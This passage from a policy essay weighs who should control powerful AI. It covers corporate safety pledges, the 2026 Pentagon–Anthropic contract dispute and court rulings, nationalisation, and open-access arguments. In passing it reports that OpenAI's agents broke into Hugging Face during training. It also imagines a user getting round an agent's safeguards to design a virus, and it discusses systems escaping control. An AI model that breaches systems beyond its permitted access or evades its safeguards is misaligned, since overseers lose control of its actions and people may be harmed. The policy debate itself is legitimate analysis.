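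Anthropic also replaced a promise with a weaker one in February 2026. Its policy had committed it to keeping the risk from its models acceptable whatever its rivals did, and to pausing if it could not. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

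Some of Anthropic's promises still depend on its competitors. If it has a model that could replace its entire research staff or that comes with a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures, it will match or exceed them. In other cases it would "strongly consider" pausing.

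I find Anthropic's reason for not pausing alone plausible.

  

The "better us than them" argument applies most strongly in a close race, when developers are also most tempted to cut corners, and it adds to that temptation. If a careful developer's lead protects the world, the developer has a reason to drop any safeguard that would let a rival overtake it, but its lead is worth less with each safeguard it drops.

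Anthropic or OpenAI may still be safer than its rivals, because a company can weaken its pledges and remain more careful than the others. Only a comparison of how developers behave could settle this. But the changes show that outsiders should not treat a developer's published promises as a reliable guide to what it will do later.

### The countries left outside

The Chinese government rejects the idea that a country's political system should determine its access to AI. In the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, regardless of their size, strength or social system. It opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold other countries back, as well as disrupting the supply chain through technological monopolies and unilateral coercion. Amodei's coalition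 would do most of the things the ministry opposed.

Later official texts take the same position. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes AI as an international public good. In a statement that September, the ministry added that AI governance must not become the "exclusive purview of wealthy nations".

China's 2023 initiative also calls for risk-based testing, which would restrict AI according to what it can do rather than who governs the country that built it. China has an obvious interest in this position, because American export controls limit its supply of chips. The position also doesn't address Amodei's main fear, since equal rights for states do not protect citizens from their own state. But it makes his hope of universal membership look distant, because either China would have to accept limits on domestic surveillance written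 by its rivals, or the coalition would have to lower its standards.

Jordan Ryan (2026) objects to the coalition on different grounds in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, written for the Toda Peace Institute a few days after Amodei's essay appeared. He agrees with Amodei that governments should be able to block dangerous models, but argues that an engineered disease or an AI system that had escaped control would not stop at the coalition's borders. Rules for such risks need verification, he argues, so inspectors must be able to see what is happening in the countries the coalition trusts least. The rules also need legitimacy, so those who must follow them should help write them. He points out that developing countries appear in Amodei's plan only as recipients of benefits, although weak health systems and poor cyberdefences leave many of them badly exposed.

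Ryan wants the UN General Assembly to begin work on verification before the next major leap in capability. Under his proposal, the most exposed countries would have a central role in setting standards. A body with wider legitimacy than any one coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. He cites the nuclear treaties as proof that rivals can share institutions.

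A defender of the coalition could reply that waiting for the whole world would take too long. A few democracies could start testing their own companies' models now, which would make everyone somewhat safer, and they could let other countries join later. Ryan himself raises the problem of verification. Negotiators spent a decade on an inspection system for the treaty banning biological weapons, and the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. He thinks this is a reason to start designing inspections early.

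Ryan's objection is weak against the coalition's rules for its own developers, which need nobody else's consent, but much stronger against the hope that outsiders will restrain themselves. A government that the coalition is trying to cut off from chips has little reason to admit the coalition's inspectors and good reason to build its own supply. Withholding chips might then slow the excluded country's work but also make it harder to see.

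### A race nobody wins

Max Tegmark, who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, thinks the coalition would cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024) attacks an earlier version of Amodei's plan, in which democracies would gain an advantage by "scaling quickly", securing their supply chain and blocking their adversaries. They would use military superiority as a threat and the benefits of AI as an incentive.

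Tegmark argues that if the West races to build powerful AI, China will almost certainly race too. Like Aguirre, he expects the winner to lose control of what it builds, so he calls the contest a "suicide race" rather than an arms race. He adds that a company that solved the control problem would have no good reason to hide the solution, because even the losers would want the winner to keep control of its AI.

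Tegmark would have countries go ahead with "tool AI", meaning controllable systems that help with specific goals, and hold back AGI until somebody can show it is safe. Regulators already require numerical safety guarantees for other dangerous technologies, such as the limit Tegmark cites of 0.0001% per hour for jet engine failure. He would require similar guarantees for AGI, covering development as well as release. He expects the United States and China each to adopt such standards out of self-interest, since neither government wants to lose power to a machine. They could then press the rest of the world to follow.

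Part of this criticism no longer applies to Amodei's 2026 plan, which does not repeat the call to scale quickly and comes with mandatory testing and a government power to block models. But that power covers deployment, and Tegmark worries about danger that begins while a system is still in training. The plan also keeps the denial of chips and the military cooperation, the parts most likely to alarm China.

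A better reply is that a large lead gives its owner time to be careful. Anthropic, for example, has promised to delay while it is well ahead. But this works only if the leader chooses caution over extending its lead and its rivals hold back in the meantime. Katzke and Futerman think rivals are unlikely to hold back if they believe the leader is about to overpower them.

Tegmark's own plan has a similar weakness because, as Carlsmith noted, a government that does not expect to lose control of AI may race anyway. One commenter on *The Hopium Wars* suggested that the central disagreement is whether loss of control is a greater danger than lasting authoritarian rule. That seems right, since the choice of leader matters far more if the more likely disaster is a permanent dictatorship than if it is a system nobody can control.

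### Judging one's own trustworthiness

People who favour giving control of powerful AI to careful holders usually consider themselves careful holders. Tegmark describes a camp within AI safety whose members say that superintelligence is inevitable, so it is better for their own group to build it. OpenAI's founders talked this way from the start. On the day it launched in December 2015, Altman told Musk that the team felt DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, did not have "do the right thing" on its side, and Musk assured the staff that "we have right on our side".

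Less than two years later, OpenAI's founders were applying the same suspicion to each other. OpenAI (2024) published their correspondence in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. In 2017 the founders were planning a company that could raise far more money. Musk wanted to be chief executive and own a majority of the shares, and he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected this to change quickly. On 20 September two of the other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, replied that the plan could leave him with absolute control over AGI. Musk had told them he did not want that, but they feared he would keep it "despite current intent to the contrary". They reminded him that they all worried about Demis Hassabis of DeepMind creating an AGI dictatorship, and argued that it would be foolish to build a structure that would let Musk become a dictator.

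OpenAI released these emails during a legal fight with Musk, so the selection probably favours its side. But Sutskever and Brockman were also hard on Altman, whose reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing, and on themselves. They admitted that the prospect of making money had influenced their decisions and kept them from pressing the question of control. They thought good intentions were too weak a safeguard for that much power, so their argument did not depend on Musk having bad ones.

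Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. OpenAI was itself founded to compete with Google, and people who had helped to build it had now founded two rivals, Anthropic and xAI. Every founder could be right that their company was safer than the one they worried about. Anthropic might be safer than OpenAI, and OpenAI safer than Google, but each new company added a competitor. A commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* feared that OpenAI and Anthropic, supposedly the two developers most concerned with safety, were speeding up progress by racing each other.

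Self-interest makes these judgements harder to trust. In his notes on Anthropic's 2023 case for itself, Andy Matuschak complained that the company had not discussed the incentives of its founders, funders and staff, all of whom would face enormous pressure to accelerate. A biased judge can still be right, so the sensible response is to have somebody else check the judgement.

Under Anthropic's scaling policy, outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company examine certain reports on the risks of its models and may publish their disagreements. But Anthropic chooses the reviewers, subject to approval by a trust it set up to hold it to its mission, and the reviewers cannot stop a model. OpenAI's old promise to step aside and help a careful rival had a similar weakness, because OpenAI would have decided for itself whether the rival was careful enough.

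The coalition of democracies would face the same difficulty. Amodei does not say who would decide whether a country met the conditions for membership. By his own account, the United States falls short of the protections he recommends, because its government can buy Americans' personal data from private companies and analyse it in bulk. If the founding members exempted themselves from conditions they applied in full to newcomers, outsiders would have good reason to think that membership depended on being an American ally.

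## The case for the state over the company

If AI companies are poor judges of their own trustworthiness, an elected government may look like a better choice to control powerful AI, because voters can remove it and courts and a legislature can restrain it. In early 2026 the US government tried to make Anthropic give up two limits on the military's use of Claude. Two arguments for state control came out of the dispute, one about power and one about democracy.

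### The contract and the ban

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic gave the department looser terms than it gave ordinary customers. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations, among other things, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI selects and attacks targets with no human involved. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next, most of which neither side disputes.

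That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause in all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill without human oversight. He also objected that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

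Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department, and he gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply it. The California court later pointed out that the label made sense only if Anthropic was a danger to national security, and that invoking the Act made sense only if the company was essential to national security.

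Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving those that depended on them six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, and a few days later he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. On the night of the ban, OpenAI said it had agreed to let the department use its models in classified work.

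### Two rulings

The department had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August the California court set aside the designation under the older law, which covers sabotage and similar subversion by an adversary. It found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. The government's lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and their only remaining argument was that they could not trust the company.

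The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also found that once Claude was running on the department's systems, Anthropic could not see what the department asked it to do, alter the model or shut it down. The company's two exclusions were promises in a contract, and it had no technical means of enforcing them.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one, under a 2018 law that defines risk more broadly. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that this law covers anyone's manipulation of a product, whatever the motive. It accepted that Anthropic probably meant well, but the company decides through training what each new version of Claude will do, and the department could not keep using an old version forever. Judge Karen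 Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at deception, not at a supplier that openly enforced its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and becoming a national security threat.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

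Meanwhile, the department was replacing Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the move was nearly complete for classified work. The department never broke with Anthropic completely, though. In April, news reports indicated that the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, had started using Anthropic's Mythos model.

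### What a state will not tolerate

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology and business newsletter Stratechery, explained the ban in terms of power. His *Anthropic and Alignment* starts from international law, which he thinks doesn't matter unless somebody can enforce it. The United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea, because North Korea has nuclear weapons. Amodei had said that selling advanced chips to China was a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and Thompson takes the comparison literally. If a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, he argues, the government would have every incentive to destroy it. If AI will be that powerful, then Anthropic is building something that could rival the military.

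Thompson concludes that the United States has two options. Anthropic can accept a subordinate position and let Congress and the President decide how its models may be used, or the government can destroy the company or remove Amodei. Thompson admits that current models are not powerful enough to rival an army. But Amodei keeps predicting that future models will be, and Thompson thinks Amodei should expect the government to believe him.

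Robert Wiblin, a podcast host who had spent years calling for more government oversight of AI, accepts much of this as a prediction. But Wiblin (2026) objects that Thompson goes from predicting what a powerful government will probably do to claiming that other people ought to accept it. A shopkeeper may be right that the local gang will burn down his shop unless he pays, and so have a reason to pay, but the gang still has no right to the money.

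The prediction would also hold for any strong state. The Chinese government has as much reason to subdue DeepSeek as the American government has to subdue Anthropic, and its success would be no evidence that it could hold powerful AI safely. Thompson prefers the US government partly because he distrusts Amodei's judgement and would rather have an elected government hold this power than a company executive, although he thinks openly released models would be safer than either having it alone. These are claims about who would use the power better, and they need support separate from the prediction.

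Noah Smith, an economics writer and a friend of Amodei's, makes part of the case for the state in his Noahpinion post *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*. He argues that a state must have a monopoly on the use of force. If a private army can defeat it, the state can no longer make laws, protect the public or carry out the will of the people. This is why Americans may own guns but not tanks with working main guns or nuclear bombs. If Anthropic alone controlled a superintelligence, Smith writes, Amodei would be "the Emperor of Earth", and if several companies each had one, their leaders would rule as warlords.

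This is a good argument against letting any private owner become strong enough to defy the government, because nobody could correct such an owner. It does not show that the government should have a superintelligence, because the state would also keep its monopoly if it stopped everyone from building one. Smith's scenario also assumes that the system does what its owner wants, which Yudkowsky, Soares and Aguirre deny.

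His argument also may not support what Hegseth did. The threat to the state's monopoly comes from a company having an overwhelmingly powerful system, not from the terms on which it sells access to a weaker one. A company that had accepted every clause the Pentagon wanted would be just as able to defy the government later.

### Why only Anthropic

The government punished one company over the terms of a contract, which was a strange response if it was worried about private power. OpenAI, Google and xAI were building similar systems, and contracts that Biddle obtained for *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) show that all three also had close ties to the military. Wiblin lists what he would have expected instead from a government that had just realised companies were building something like private nuclear weapons. It would look at the whole industry, make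 rules to stop incompetent developers from building such systems or letting the designs leak to China, and try to keep AI researchers on its side. It would probably also ask Congress for new powers.

Thompson could reply that the other companies had already accepted the subordinate position he describes, so the government had no dispute with them. But the government's safety would then depend on a promise that, on Thompson's own assumptions, these companies may one day be strong enough to break. As Wiblin says, offering looser contract terms would hardly make OpenAI or xAI safe.

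In Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, written shortly before the ban, Scott Alexander suggested a more mundane explanation. He thought Claude was probably the only sufficiently good model already connected to the military's classified systems, that replacing it would be annoying, and that Hegseth did not like being refused. Alexander pointed out that the department had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy when it signed the contract. He argued that it should not have accepted those limits if it could not fight with them, and that it was free to cancel and hire OpenAI or Google.

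He conceded that the dispute might have been a real national security problem if there were no other AI companies. That concession is important because the state's case for overriding a supplier is much stronger when the supplier has something essential that nobody else can provide. In 2026 several companies could provide it, and by the autumn the department had largely shown this by switching suppliers.

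Neither court found that Anthropic was more dangerous than its rivals. The California court thought the government was punishing criticism, and the D.C. Circuit thought it was reacting to the company's refusal to accept a contract term. Two of the appeals judges had worried about the technology itself at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Gregory Katsas called the model unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both descriptions apply equally to the models that replaced Claude. If unpredictability makes a model too dangerous for the military, the Pentagon should not have hired OpenAI. Otherwise, Anthropic differed from its rivals in its willingness to refuse.

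### What elections can and cannot do

Palmer Luckey, who founded the military contractor Anduril, made an argument about democracy, asking whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the armed forces. He argued that applying terms that sound simple involves difficult decisions. If a contract allows autonomous weapons only for defence, for example, somebody still has to decide what counts as autonomous, and whether defending an aircraft during an attack on another country counts as defence. If the supplier's terms settle such questions, the supplier is making military policy, and voters cannot replace Amodei for making it badly, as they could a president.

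Thompson thought this was a good argument but did not rely on it, because his own would apply even to an undemocratic state. The America First Policy Institute, which sided with the government in the case, made a narrower version of the argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) wrote that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that if a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses, commanders cannot be sure what they can rely on.

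Luckey has a point, because whether a private veto is used well depends on who holds it. People who sided with Anthropic should imagine a supplier whose views they dislike. One commenter on Smith's essay thought Amodei was right but remembered objecting when Elon Musk decided who could use his Starlink satellites, because that seemed like conducting foreign policy.

Luckey's argument shows that Anthropic should not run the military, but it does not show that Anthropic must help with whatever the military wants to do. Wiblin thinks the phrase "believe in democracy" conflates these two claims, and that letting the state force people to work on projects they oppose makes a country less democratic. He agrees that the Pentagon could reasonably have ended the contract. Dean Ball, a policy writer whom Smith quotes at length, took much the same view. Ball doubted that companies should write policy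 limits into military contracts, but thought the Pentagon should have cancelled the contract and said so publicly rather than threatening the company's survival.

Wiblin also cites a poll in which nearly twice as many Americans supported AI companies restricting military use of their tools as said the military should use the tools however it wants. This weakens the claim that Anthropic was defying the public, but it does not give Anthropic a mandate, because a poll is not an election and opinion could easily change during a war.

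Elections are a weak protection against the two uses Anthropic excluded, which is a harder problem for Luckey. To vote out a government that abuses its power, people have to know about the abuse and be free to organise against it. Secret surveillance keeps them from knowing, and the government can use it to stop them organising. Amodei warned that autonomous weapons would not refuse unlawful orders. Elections also do little for an unpopular minority if most voters are happy for the government to watch it.

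Courts and laws are supposed to cover these gaps, and the Pentagon's clause limited the department to lawful uses. But Alexander expected the department to ignore the law when convenient, and thought the work would be so highly classified that Anthropic could not reveal an illegal order, let alone challenge it in court. American judges are also reluctant to overrule the executive on military matters. When the D.C. Circuit (2026) refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed a limited financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military obtained vital AI during an active conflict. Its September ruling left it to the President and the Secretary of War to balance the risks, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

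Anthropic's exclusions were also weak protection. The company could not see what the department did with Claude, and a less scrupulous supplier could replace it. Congress could do far better by banning certain uses. A ban would bind every supplier and agency, and voters could change it by electing different people. Wiblin argues that a far-sighted secretary would welcome limits that might restrain a worse successor. His argument applies even more to a law than to a contract. Thompson also wants new laws on surveillance. He and Amodei are closer on this than their dispute suggests, and disagree mainly about what a company should do before Congress acts.

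Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, accused Anthropic's defenders of hypocrisy, writing that everyone who had wanted government control of AI now opposed it. Wiblin answered that people can want the government to supervise companies without wanting it to be free to do anything it likes with their products. He would give a fire chief the power to close streets for safety, but would object if the chief closed them to collect bribes.

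### Regulating AI as a weapon

Smith thinks the argument about military contracts distracted people from the more urgent danger that an AI agent could help someone commit mass murder. A chatbot could only give advice, but an agent could do much of the work. He imagines an angry teenager who gets round an agent's safeguards and has it design a deadly virus and order a sample from a laboratory. He thinks AI agents will soon be more powerful than tanks, which governments keep from the public, yet almost anyone can use an agent without a licence or outside monitoring.

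Smith recognises the strongest objection, that people also commit murder with cars. Governments allow cars because the economy depends on them, and AI agents may become just as useful. But he suspects that governments have left agents alone mainly because nobody has yet used one for a terrible attack, much as few people thought of airliners as weapons before 11 September 2001.

Weapons regulation would be very different from what the Pentagon asked for. Hegseth wanted fewer limits on the government's use of AI, whereas Smith worries about the public's use of it. Most weapons regulation leaves production to private companies, so Smith's comparison supports licences and monitoring more than state ownership. Arms laws also usually exempt the armed forces, so AI laws modelled on them would not restrict the government's use of AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons.

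### Nationalisation

Some people would go further and have the state take over the companies. Alex Karp, the head of the military software company Palantir, warned the industry that this would happen if it took away white-collar jobs while refusing to help the armed forces. Ackerman (2026) recommends nationalization in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, arguing that a weapon of mass destruction cannot be left to oligarchs.

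Ackerman attacks a draft bill from Anthropic that would let regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage. He reads this as permission to kill up to 50, which is unfair because a law can set a threshold for blocking models in advance and still penalize smaller harms afterwards. He is more persuasive about secrecy. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, has said there is a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, and people outside the companies have no good way to tell whether such warnings are sincere or meant to impress investors.

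Inspectors could deal with much of the secrecy without the government owning anything. If Hubinger is right, a change of owner may not help much. A public laboratory would have the advantage of being able to stop work without answering to shareholders, but it would be under pressure to stay ahead of China, and its engineers would use the same training methods. The more the danger comes from the system itself, the more Ackerman's evidence supports stopping the work rather than nationalising it.

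Nationalisation would also remove a check. In the invented figures used earlier, the system itself carried a 1% risk. A careless holder added six points, a careful one added one, and sole, unchecked control added five. A careless company under effective government supervision therefore carries a 7% risk. If the government takes over the company and runs it carefully, but nobody supervises the government, the risk is still 7% (1% + 1% + 5%). Public ownership is an improvement only if a court, a legislature or somebody else outside the agency in charge can still stop it.

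The Anthropic dispute is a reason to worry about state control. If the California court was right, the administration tried to cripple a company for criticising it. After nationalisation, the same officials would control every leading developer, and no independent supplier would be left to refuse them.

### The September accord

The same administration asked for very little oversight of how companies build AI. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that an executive order in June did not compel companies to share information about their latest models. On 29 September, while the administration's lawyers were still fighting Anthropic in court, Trump signed a voluntary accord with Amodei and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives its formal name as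 the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies agreed to adopt internal controls and to have an independent outside auditor test them. But the auditor's reports go to a committee of each company's board. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, objects that no public authority receives the reports or can punish a company that ignores them. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), but Görgen notes that he gave it no defined powers.

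This counts against using Thompson's argument to explain the ban, since a government that feared a rival power would be unlikely to let that power supervise itself. It does not refute Thompson, who predicted only that a state would subdue a company once its AI rivalled an army, and the administration may not believe that such AI is close. Letting companies supervise themselves is also hard to reconcile with Luckey's principle. Under the accord, company executives still decide whether to train a model that could help someone start a pandemic, which affects the public at least as much as the terms of a military contract.

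## The case for wide access

The September accord leaves a few company executives in charge of the most capable models, and nationalisation would put a few officials in charge instead. Some people think the real problem is that so few people are in charge, whoever they are. They argue that if a system is too dangerous for the public to have, it is even more dangerous when only a few people have it, because nobody else can stand up to them.

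### Howard's argument

Jeremy Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, made an early version of this argument. Howard is a co-founder of fast.ai, a group that teaches people to build AI. He was answering a white paper, many of whose authors had links to OpenAI and Google, that proposed safety standards for frontier models and perhaps a licence to develop them. Howard assumed, for the sake of argument, that AI would become the most powerful technology in history. (If it did not, he thought such rules would be unnecessary but bearable.) He then reasoned as follows:

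1. A frontier model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that its users will do no harm with it.
2. The only way to prevent misuse is therefore to keep the model itself from the public and offer a restricted service, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 through ChatGPT.
3. People with the full model have far more power than people with the service. They can retrain it for any purpose, study its inner workings and use it to build better models, so their lead grows.
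4. Everyone who wants money or power will try to get the full model. Rich organisations will train their own, which cost about $100 million in 2023. Others will use theft, bribery or blackmail, or seek jobs at the companies and the licensing board.
5. Restriction will not stop them, because weights are easy to copy and people can pool their gaming computers to train new models. Governments could prevent this only by monitoring everybody's computer.
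6. The most powerful technology therefore ends up with the rich and the unscrupulous, while everyone else makes do with the service. Howard expected so large a gap to end in violence or subjugation.

Howard wanted developers to consider releasing even the most powerful models openly. He argued that most people would use them to create and to protect. He thought the world's security experts, working with the best AI and sharing their results, would keep people safer than a handful of staff at one company could. He compared this to the Enlightenment, when thinkers asked what would happen if everyone had an education and a vote. He still wanted to regulate how people use AI, by making users liable for the harm they did and requiring anyone who connected AI to sensitive infrastructure to disclose it.

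If weights are as easy to steal as Howard says, no small group could keep them to itself for long. He can answer that thieves and rich companies would get copies while a law-abiding hospital would not. That is plausible where the law forbids open release, as Howard feared European Union law soon would, but less so where anyone may download a good model. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the US government debated such a ban in 2026 and decided against it.

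Howard also claimed that developing a model is harmless because a model can't hurt anyone until somebody uses it. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during training and testing. Howard could reply that connecting an agent to a network already counts as using it. A law about use would then have to cover what developers do inside their own laboratories, which would bring back much of the oversight he wanted to avoid.

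### Protecting the targets

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they regard a catastrophe caused by a misaligned system as speculative. They propose replacing non-proliferation with resilience, meaning a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

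Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a fraudster who asks a model to write a persuasive email. The request doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or for stealing passwords, because the rest of the plan exists only in the fraudster's own software. Safeguards inside the model will therefore either block honest users or miss criminals. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training work no matter who or what wrote the email. To guard against biological weapons, they propose controlling dangerous materials and screening orders from laboratories.

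They also think restricting access creates its own weaknesses. If many products rely on the same model, one flaw exposes them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If only a few companies have full access to the best models, only their employees can study the safety of those models in depth. And a society that relies on keeping a model secret will be unprepared if the weights leak.

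In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan defended this position against the journalist Derek Thompson, who thought AI's dangers justified extraordinary government restrictions. Their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. A nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium or something equally hard to get, whereas the main techniques for building AI are widely known and a rival state can match a frontier model within months. To stop AI from spreading, a government would have to restrict open models and then ordinary customers' access to closed ones. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt the restrictions would end there, since the next powerful digital technology would raise the same fears.

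Kapoor and Narayanan point out that, for years, freely available programs have found software flaws far faster than any person can. Defenders gained more from these programs than attackers did, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that transitions to new technology can be rough. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines, and schools, hospitals and power grids are now at real risk from AI. They call industry efforts such as Project Glasswing important but insufficient.

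The main practical weakness of resilience is that it depends on so many people. Legislatures must fund it, agencies must cooperate, and thousands of hospitals and water companies must improve their security. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government is not good at this sort of work. They still prefer resilience to relying on a single barrier, because one breakthrough that made training cheap could remove that barrier all at once.

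### How much time restriction buys

Howard thought there was no hurry, citing an estimate that the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 was below 1%. That estimate looks very hard to defend now. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) contrasts the chatbots of 2024 with the AI that proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, in 2026.

Someone can be much more alarmed about AI misuse and still oppose lasting restrictions. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts that AI could help terrorists attack infrastructure or release new diseases, that some will try, and that a single attack could kill millions. But she rejects the conclusion that governments must therefore stop dangerous capabilities from ever becoming widely available.

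Her reason is that the best model costs more to train each year, while matching any given level of ability gets rapidly cheaper. Regulators can follow the frontier by watching a few enormous data centres, but to keep one ability from everyone, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox, they have to watch more and more computers. Toner imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium each year, until inspectors have to worry about the traces in ordinary soil. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, likewise found that restriction becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and added that it impedes beneficial uses along with harmful ones.

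Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a frontier model first gains an ability and when that ability becomes widely available. She says defenders should use this time to secure critical infrastructure, build better cyberdefences, screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many diseases. She supports delaying open releases to lengthen the buffer. Kapoor and Narayanan come close to this view when they say that restricting access may help in the short run and that testing before release can give defenders more time.

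The buffer is now very short. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and promotes open models, estimated in 2026 that open models trailed closed ones by about 4.4 months, judging by the length of the tasks each could complete. A few months may be enough to fix a flaw in widely used software, but not to modernise a hospital's computers or develop a vaccine from scratch. So the short gap weakens the case for restriction, but it also makes adaptation less likely to succeed and each extra month of delay more valuable. Defenders can gain some time by starting early. Toner thought in 2025 that defenders could already foresee models able to help novices make known pathogens, so work on defences against them should begin at once.

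At the start of December 2026, for example, US agencies and eight large technology companies urged everyone to move quickly to encryption that can resist quantum computers. In the AI newsletter *AI #197*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) warned that AI would keep gaining abilities nobody had thought to prepare for, and that the consequences could be terrifying, especially if American companies with closed models did not have a large lead. If open models gained the same abilities on the same day as closed ones, users would have to replace their encryption while attackers were already breaking it.

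### Defence without a protector

Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to speed up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers, as long as those technologies don't give a central authority more power. The title of *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". His examples include air filters, tests that detect new viruses in sewage, and vaccines that ordinary medical facilities anywhere could make from published instructions.

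He criticises people who want to decentralise AI but neglect defence. If attacking is easier than defending, he argues, a society in which everyone has powerful tools faces a constant risk of catastrophe. It may also turn to somebody who offers protection and never gives up power. This qualifies Howard's argument, because wide access could itself lead to the domination it was supposed to prevent.

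Buterin does not trust a central protector either, because the danger often comes from the centre. He thinks that armed forces are the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligence, and that governments usually exempt their own from safety laws.

He also asks what to do if superintelligence is only a few years away and defences will not be ready. He would start with legal liability, possibly including the owners of computers that an AI system hacks and uses to do harm. If that was too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Large-scale AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies, at least one with no military ties, approved their use each week. Each approval would cover all such chips or none, so the bodies could not exempt a favoured country. Someone can therefore support wide access to present systems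 and still want a way to withhold much stronger ones from everyone for a time.

In November 2026, Buterin attacked "Plan C", which Scott Alexander had defended. Under this plan, careful AI companies would build dangerous systems as far ahead of everyone else as possible, use their lead to make the systems safer, and release them just before less careful rivals caught up. Buterin sees little practical difference between this and an open bid for national dominance, because in both cases the people racing ahead believe they are the good guys. He described his confidence in all this as "medium".

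According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), Buterin argued in an essay that if several companies followed Plan C, each might come to see the others as threats. He also complained that the companies' plans for sharing the gains gave people in other countries nothing they could enforce. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports that he thinks open weights can reduce the advantage of closed laboratories and give more people defensive tools.

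### Three separate claims

Supporters of wide access often run together three claims:

- Wide access prevents domination.
- Wide access improves defence.
- Restriction fails anyway.

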